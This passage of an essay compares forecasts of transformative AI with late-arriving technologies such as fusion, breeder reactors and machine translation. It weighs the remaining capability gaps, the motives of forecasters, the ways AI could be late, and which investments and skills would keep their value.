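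After Anthropic published a chart in September 2026 of how much of its research AI was doing, Narayanan objected that giving tasks to an AI is not the same as automating the research process, and that automating the process does not guarantee faster progress. On Anthropic's scale, the share of work at the highest level of automation was still zero. Narayanan also pointed out that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. If every researcher uses the same few AI models, they may pursue similar ideas.

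METR's later estimate partly addresses his point because it concerns the speed of progress rather than the number of tasks researchers hand over. It is still a rough estimate for a single company. Narayanan (2026) also takes the possibility seriously. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, he defends the idea of AI as a normal technology "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement causes a sudden break, but he doubts that even this would put everyone out of work at once.

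Among the late technologies, only breeder reactors had a feedback loop comparable to AI's, since each reactor was supposed to produce fuel for the next. India's planners greatly overestimated how fast the loop would work because they allowed too little time for plutonium to get from one reactor to the next. The corresponding delay in AI research is the time needed to run experiments on a limited number of chips. It is much shorter than the years that reprocessing plutonium takes, but forecasters could underestimate it too.

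### The parts that are still missing

In September 2026, Patel asked three AI researchers what the most likely reason would be if no intelligence explosion had happened by 2036. 张 reports their answers. Beren Millidge thought AI might excel on every test and still fail in the real world. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, described a cycle in which each new model seems astonishing at first but rather dull after some use, because it lacks judgment. He thought the cycle might repeat more times than people expect. Charlie O'Neill suggested that further progress might need a fundamentally new method that today's AI might be unable to invent.

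Each of these has a precedent in machine translation or 1960s AI. But none of the three researchers thought such a failure was the most likely outcome. Schulman expects AI to beat top experts at all the intellectual work people do on computers within three or four years.

They also identified a specific gap, which is that people learn on the job, whereas a model that developers update in small steps starts losing older abilities after a few hundred updates. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, agrees that this kind of limitation makes models less productive at work, although he expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 2030. Closing this gap looks more like the fusion planners' search for wall materials than like the problems of early AI, because researchers know what they are looking for. The fusion planners also knew what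 they needed, but they did not find it on time.

Physical skill is another gap. Brooks predicts that the hands of robots in everyday use will remain "pathetic" compared with human ones beyond 2036. He argues that robot companies are collecting the wrong data, and that walking robots are unsafe near people because they are heavy and can fall. Erdil, who is not an extreme optimist, expects AI-controlled robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027. A laboratory demonstration wouldn't refute Brooks, whose prediction is about products, but he would clearly be wrong if ordinary families owned such robots by 2030.

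In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR and the journalist Timothy Lee disagree about when AI could keep itself running and growing if every person died. Cotra thinks this is fairly close, while Lee thinks it may never happen. Much of their argument is about robots and knowledge that skilled workers have never written down. To capture that knowledge, theahura proposes paying people to record themselves at work and training AI on the recordings. This has a better chance of working than the rules that expert system companies wrote from interviews, because a network can learn things from a recording that the worker couldn't have explained. It would still take time in jobs where good examples are scarce or private.

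### Who is making the forecasts

Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that by early 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all forecast AGI within five years. All three companies needed investors, which gave their leaders a reason to predict that AGI would arrive soon. Fusion companies, carmakers and IBM were in similar circumstances when they forecast early arrivals for their own technologies.

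But some of the earliest dates now come from people who want the industry to slow down. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause in the most advanced AI development, which investors would be unlikely to welcome. They also have a reason to favor an early date, since it makes their warning more urgent. Erdil gives one of the later dates although he works for an AI company, and Narayanan and Kapoor are writing a book about AI as a normal technology. Forecasters' motives are a reason to check the evidence, but in this case they don't all favor the same conclusion.

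Recent forecasts by AI enthusiasts have also tended to underestimate how much money the industry would invest and earn. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, projected $520 billion of AI infrastructure investment for 2026, well below the amount now likely. Two other forecasters Matthews follows, Cotra and Peter Wildeford, expected AI companies to earn much less in 2025 than they did. Matthews, who dismissed worries about advanced AI in 2015 and now says he was wrong, works for a funder that supports AI safety, so he has an interest too. But the figures can be checked, and for the earlier technologies such figures usually fell short of the forecasts. Investment is weaker evidence that AI is different, because heavy spending can also be a sign of a bubble.

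On the whole, AI looks less likely to be late than the older technologies were, at least for the first two levels of arrival. The products exist, trials are quick and the expected dates have moved closer. The resemblance is much stronger for large economic changes, where AI depends on the same slow institutions as other technologies.

### Three ways AI could be late

Like machine translation, AI could succeed completely, but decades later than forecast. Models would keep improving at mathematics and programming, but they could not learn a job or exercise judgment until someone invented a new method. If the delay were as long as translation's, transformative AI would arrive around 2080. This seems unlikely, because far more people are looking for new methods now than in 1966, and they have far better computers. A delay of ten or fifteen years seems more plausible.

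AI could instead resemble nuclear power, which worked on time but cost too much. About 20% of respondents told McKinsey that operating costs had limited their use of AI. These costs are probably not the main danger, since each generation of models can usually do the last one's work for less. The cost of checking a model's work may be harder to reduce. Human correction made up much of the cost of the US Air Force's machine translations in the 1960s. An AI doctor that is right 99% of the time could still need a human doctor to look at every case, because nobody knows in advance which 1% it will get wrong.

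The forecasters could also declare success after changing the goal, which Brooks calls "hemming and hawing". "Flying car" once meant an aircraft that could also drive on roads, but companies now use the term for electric helicopters without wheels. Waymo's taxis have no driver, but remote staff advise them in situations the software can't handle, and the company pays casual workers to shut doors that passengers leave open. Brooks expects that humanoid robots will similarly get wheels instead of feet but still be called humanoid.

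AI is especially prone to being declared a success before it has the expected effects, because people already use "AGI" to mean several different things. A company could announce AGI in 2029 with some justification while most people went on working as before. This is probably the most likely kind of delay, since it requires only that AI keep improving and the economy keep changing slowly. A plan that depends on transformative AI should therefore refer to something the planner cares about, such as wages or employment in their own occupation, rather than to a company's announcement.

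Governments could also deliberately slow AI down, a possibility the older cases barely cover. Lifland and colleagues' date assumes that nobody does so by much. If governments did, a missed date would reveal little about whether the forecasters had understood the technology. ERDA's 1998 date for fusion is similarly hard to score because Congress never funded the plan behind it.

### What would keep its value

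Chips would lose value fastest in a long delay. In an invented example, a data centre costs 100, with 60 spent on chips that last five years and 40 on a building and power supply that last 25. If the expected customers come ten years late, the chips are worthless and the building and power supply have lost two-fifths of their value, which leaves 24. Revenue from today's customers would offset some of the loss. In *The Cost of Abundance*, the anonymous blogger Hunchfox (2026) estimates that companies will spend about $3.8 trillion on AI infrastructure between 2023 and 2030, and expects most of it to be unprofitable and some data centres to sell for far less than they cost. This is one person's guess, but the same thing happened to the optical fibre of the 1990s.

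Skills have kept their value better than equipment. At a conference in 2015, Matthews met several people who went on to build careers in AI, including Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Amanda Askell, who shaped Claude's personality. Transformative AI still hasn't arrived, but their work has already become valuable because AI was useful along the way. The work of engineers who studied fusion reactor walls did not become valuable in this way. Matthews names people who succeeded, so these examples don't show that every early career in AI did. They do suggest choosing work that would be worth doing even if AI stayed roughly as capable as it is now.

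The same test applies to public policy. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They prefer making society more resilient to many kinds of accidents and attacks. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, come closest to a plan for a slow arrival. They expect human and organisational change to determine the pace, and they have founded a research group to study what holds AI back and how institutions should reform.

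Backup systems for hospitals or better defences against cyberattacks would be worth having whether transformative AI came in 2028 or 2060. Kokotajlo would object that they might do very little against a superintelligence in 2028, and that a government that waited to see which date was right would have no time left to act. Erdil thinks it is too early for a pause, but he agrees with Kokotajlo that even a 20% chance of such rapid change calls for a serious plan.
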